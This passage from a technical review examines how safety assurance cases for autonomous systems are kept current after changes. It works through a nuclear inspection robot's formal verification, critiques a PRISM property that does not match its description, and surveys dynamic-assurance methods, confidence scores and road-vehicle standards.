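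The owner could instead limit the robot to 0.89 m/s. It would still stop within 1.1 metres, and the sensor tests would still be sufficient. An explicit argument makes it easier to compare the two options before anyone spends a week on tests.

Working out these effects is called change-impact analysis. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviews 26 approaches to it, dating from 2000 to 2020. It separates claims that a change affects directly, such as G5, from claims that it affects through a ripple, such as G2. Only eight approaches traced ripples automatically. Seventeen could raise false alarms, for example by flagging G3 because somebody edited the file containing the braking threshold. Three traced ripples without false alarms. One of these had no tool, and another treated every change as a new hardware failure rate. The third, Checkable Safety Cases, had a tool that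 checked whether the argument was consistent with other models of the system.

Impact analysis can also miss effects, because it follows only recorded links. If the heavier battery tilts the robot and points its sensor at the floor, G2 may be false even at 1.1 metres, but nothing in the argument links the battery to the sensor's angle.

### Markers that connect claims to evidence

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose to store the information needed for updates in the GSN goals themselves. Their framework has three phases: design, operation and later evolution. Each goal carries markers that software can read. For G5, the markers might develop as follows:

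| Phase | Marker | Content for G5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | `monitor_expr` and `monitor_id` | Check that the braking rate is at least 0.5 m/s²; the monitor's name |
| Design | `evidence_cost` | Half a day of brake tests |
| Operation | `Reopened` | The monitor measured 0.4 m/s²; its log |
| Evolution | `impact_summary` | Invalid |
| Evolution | `regeneration_plan` | Repeat the brake tests by hand |
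| Evolution | `EvidenceProvided` | New measurements and a new version number |

Another marker, `DeferredEvidence`, identifies claims that still lack evidence or need it again. A goal can also have a confidence threshold, such as 0.95. If the goal's confidence score falls below the threshold, the framework reopens it even if no monitor has reported a violation.

After a software update or a persistent alarm, engineers collect the differences between the old and new models, the monitor logs, any incident reports and the reopened goals. They then use impact analysis to classify each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain, and decide what to redo first based on cost and importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not give a formula for weighing the two, and a team that started with the cheapest checks could leave verifying a robot's brakes until last.

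Most of this is still a plan. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built tools for the design phase, and they insert the markers by hand. They leave the monitors, the confidence updates and the automated impact analysis to future work.

### The nuclear inspection robot

The case study is a wheeled robot that visits four waypoints in a nuclear store and measures radiation at each. A software layer called the safety wrapper has three modes. In Patrol, the robot drives at full speed. If radiation passes a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution and slows the robot. If radiation passes a second, higher threshold, the wrapper switches to Emergency Retrieval, where the robot halts and waits for somebody to collect it. The wrapper ignores the operator's commands in both Caution and Emergency Retrieval.

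Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled the software in RoboChart and wrote eight groups of assertions for FDR to check. The groups cover determinism, deadlock, the order of waypoints, mode changes, speed, blocked commands, staying in Emergency Retrieval, and stopping when the battery is low. FDR found the wrapper deterministic and free of deadlock after searching 209 states.

The assertion about mode changes requires each radiation reading to lead to the right speed command. It concerns only traces, so a wrapper that received a critical reading and froze would pass, much like the chemical detector that never drops its flag. The deadlock check rules out this failure by showing that the wrapper can always do something next. After a reading, the specification allows only the right speed command, so a wrapper that passes both checks must offer it.

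They also built a PRISM model to answer questions about probability. On each move, the modelled robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. Otherwise, the next reading has a 2% chance of being critical, an 8% chance of being a warning and a 90% chance of being safe.

The two models seem to differ in how the robot behaves in Caution. The RoboChart specification requires full speed after every safe reading, so the robot would speed up again once the radiation dropped, unless the wrapper ignored safe readings in that mode. The PRISM model has no transition from Caution back to Patrol, so the robot stays slow. Anyone citing both models in an assurance case would need to establish which behaviour the real robot has.

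Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, the PRISM2GSN plugin runs PRISM and writes an updated argument for the assurance-case tool AdvoCATE. The argument has one main goal and a subgoal for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence. An engineer who edits only the robot's model has to save the property file again to trigger an update. Engineers also have to link the FDR results by hand, a step that Yan and colleagues' pipeline automates for RoboChart.

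### A formula that differs from its description

One of the PRISM properties is

P≥1 [F (rad=1 ∧ sw=1)]

Here rad=1 means a warning-level reading, sw=1 means Caution mode, and F means "now or later". The formula means that, with probability 1, the reading will at some point be at warning level while the robot is in Caution, so it can be true only if practically every mission encounters warning-level radiation. This differs from the guarantee Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode.

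In their model, many missions do not. The probability of four moves with only safe readings is

(0.99 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ 0.63

The event in the formula therefore has a probability of at most 0.37, and a correct check would reject even a robot that responded perfectly to every warning. In a store where every mission involved several warnings, the formula would instead accept a robot that slowed down for one warning and ignored the rest.

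The description calls for a formula such as

P≥1 [G ((rad=1 ∧ sw=0) ⇒ F sw=1)]

where G means "at every moment" and sw=0 means Patrol. Whenever a robot in Patrol reads a warning, it must then enter Caution. A mission without warnings satisfies the formula.

The published model also violates the corrected formula, in about 9% of missions, because the model itself has a fault. Movement and mode changes are in separate modules with no shared steps, and PRISM chooses at random among the available steps. After a warning, the robot is therefore as likely to drive to the next waypoint as to switch to Caution first. If it drives on first and its later readings are safe, it never slows down. Modellers could fix this by letting the robot move only when its mode matches its latest reading.

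Two other properties have similar problems. The first should show that operators never give commands outside Patrol, but its variable stays true once a command has been given. If an operator steers the robot in Patrol, as the rules allow, the property is violated as soon as the robot enters Caution. The second measures the risk that the battery falls below a safe minimum of 30 units. A mission spent entirely in Patrol uses 80 of the battery's 100 units, leaving 20, so it counts as a battery failure even though the mission succeeds.

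PRISM2GSN cannot detect these errors, because it reruns the formulas without comparing them with their descriptions.

### When to update the argument

A robot may need a new assessment within a second, but a safety engineer may need days to review an argument. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore uses a dynamic assurance case to compute a measure of confidence during a mission. Engineers revise the written argument between missions, since its main purpose is to convince people.

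This was tried on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance from the centreline. A simpler statistical model then computes the probability that the true distance is below 2 metres, now and over the next two seconds. If the probability of exceeding 2 metres reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. Other software uses this probability to tell the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Engineers chose the 30% threshold by judging how to avoid both accidents and needless stops.

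In one test, under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm, the statistical model identified 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline, while the network's own estimates revealed only 1%. But the model also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit.

Between missions, engineers can compare operating records with the risk that regulators approved. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, want to detect "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures and conclude from the lack of accidents that the system is still safe. For example, the warehouse manager might skip the patrol robot's brake tests to save time. There might be no collision for months, even though G5 is no longer supported. Denney and Pai therefore define measurements for each safeguard as well as for accidents.

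*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) gives a rule for updating such estimates. Suppose the patrol robot's designers expected its sensor to miss a box on two patrols in 1,000. Over the next 500 patrols, the rule allows one miss. If there are four, the estimate becomes (2 + 4)/(1,000 + 500), or 0.4%, twice the original.

The rule rounds the tolerated number of misses to the nearest whole number, which can hide the drift it is meant to detect. If engineers review the records every 300 patrols, the expected number of misses is 0.6, which rounds to one. A sensor that misses a box once in every 300 patrols therefore never triggers an update, although its failure rate is two-thirds higher than planned. A running total over all patrols would show the difference.

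ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues developed, completes the assurance argument while the system runs. Before deployment, engineers verify the software that controls adaptation and prepare a partial GSN argument with placeholders. When the system changes its own configuration, it verifies the new configuration and fills the placeholders with the results. It keeps every version of the argument for auditors.

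The ENTRUST example is an underwater vehicle that can change its speed and switch sensors on or off. It has to take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. If a sensor slows down, the vehicle uses PRISM to search for a combination of speed and sensors that still meets these requirements. If it finds none within two seconds, it must stop. ENTRUST assumes that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct, so it would not help engineers who had set the wrong energy limit.

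ReASSURE (Murphy, Carwehl and colleagues, 2025) is for changes that engineers make, such as software updates, as well as for persistent alarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who took their own cost tags and impact analysis from ReASSURE, write that it identifies the affected parts of the argument and uses cost tags to plan the new evidence. An earlier method from Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2016) produces a partly updated assurance case for an automotive system, with guidance for the engineer completing it.

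These approaches would suit different changes to the patrol robot. ENTRUST could handle a choice among speeds that the robot's designers had already modelled. The heavier battery needs something like ReASSURE, because somebody has to weigh the robot, test its brakes and decide whether the sensor tests still suffice.

### Confidence scores

It is unclear what the 95% threshold in Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework measures. If the patrol robot passes 59 independent brake tests, its engineers can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 5% of such tests. They need 299 passes to be equally confident that it fails fewer than 1%. Both claims would score 0.95, although the first permits five times as many failures as the second. An expert might also give a score of 0.95 to a claim that nobody can test.

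Thresholds on separate goals can miss a general decline. Suppose confidence in G2, G3, G4 and G5 falls from 0.99 to 0.96 each. None of these goals reopens, but the possible doubt about G1 rises from 4% to 16%. The framework would catch this only if G1 had its own threshold and a sound rule for calculating its score. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on an assurance tool called CLARISSA, describes such a rule, in which the doubt about the main claim is normally the sum of the doubts about the evidence. CLARISSA's designers use the total to find weak parts of an argument and compare arguments, not to make overall decisions.

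Such restraint seems wise, because the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), some techniques can also give implausible results, and interviews with 19 practitioners suggest that they are sceptical too. Defenders of a newer method, Assurance 2.0, expect it to avoid these problems. Researchers are still working on what the numbers mean, as the title of *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) indicates.

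The taxiing aircraft's score has a firmer basis, because the simulator records the true distance from the centreline and Asaadi and colleagues could check the score against it. There is no such record for checking the claim that a whole argument is sound. Numbers are therefore most useful at the lower levels of the argument, for measurable quantities.

### Systems that verify themselves again

Leahy and colleagues want an autonomous system to work out how much a change has weakened its original verification and, if necessary, warn users that it has become less reliable. The software that updates the system's verification must itself be verified, but this need not lead to an endless series of verifiers.

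In ENTRUST, the vehicle's configuration changes, but the software that verifies it does not, so engineers can examine that software once, before deployment. They rely on a large set of tests to show that the program running the controller models works correctly, so formal results about those models depend partly on those tests. A stricter design could require a proof of each new configuration and check that proof with a small, fixed proof checker.

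Time is a more practical limit. PRISM took at least 40 seconds for each office in Yan and colleagues' mail-robot model, far more than the two seconds allowed here. The underwater vehicle also has ten sensors that can each be on or off, giving 1,024 combinations at every speed.

A robot that verifies itself can also reach a false conclusion if it relies on an outdated measurement. If the patrol robot measures its braking rate on a dry floor and then enters a wet aisle, it can verify its plan against the stored value and still hit a box. Somebody has to decide when it should measure again. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) proposes that people and the system produce new evidence together throughout the system's life. For example, the robot could repeat its calculations after every brake test, while its engineers review which assumptions it tests.

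### What regulators and standards require

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published their Trilateral Principles for AI. As Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise them, the regulators expect more assurance for systems with greater autonomy or more serious consequences. They also want modular designs, ways for people to intervene, and safety documents that change with the system. During operation, developers should control configuration changes and detect drift.

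Abeywickrama and colleagues consider their framework consistent with these principles. It connects evidence to claims over a system's life, at least in theory. The inspection robot fits the principle about human intervention less well. At critical radiation levels, it halts and ignores its operator, so somebody may have to fetch it from the most radioactive place on its route. FDR can verify that the robot follows this rule, but a regulator could reasonably ask whether the rule protects the right party.

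For road vehicles, the voluntary standard ISO 26262 and the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600 both call for a safety case that reflects the current system. Cârlan and colleagues explain that engineers must analyse the impact of a change before updating the case. UL 4600 also applies this to changes in the intended surroundings. By the same reasoning, a new floor polish in the warehouse would require a review even if the robot had not changed.

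Neither standard prescribes a technique for this work, so two manufacturers could follow the same standard and still disagree about whether a heavier battery requires new sensor tests. When Cârlan and colleagues completed their review, safety engineers in industry still did the work by hand, and poor management of changes had already contributed to accidents and recalls.
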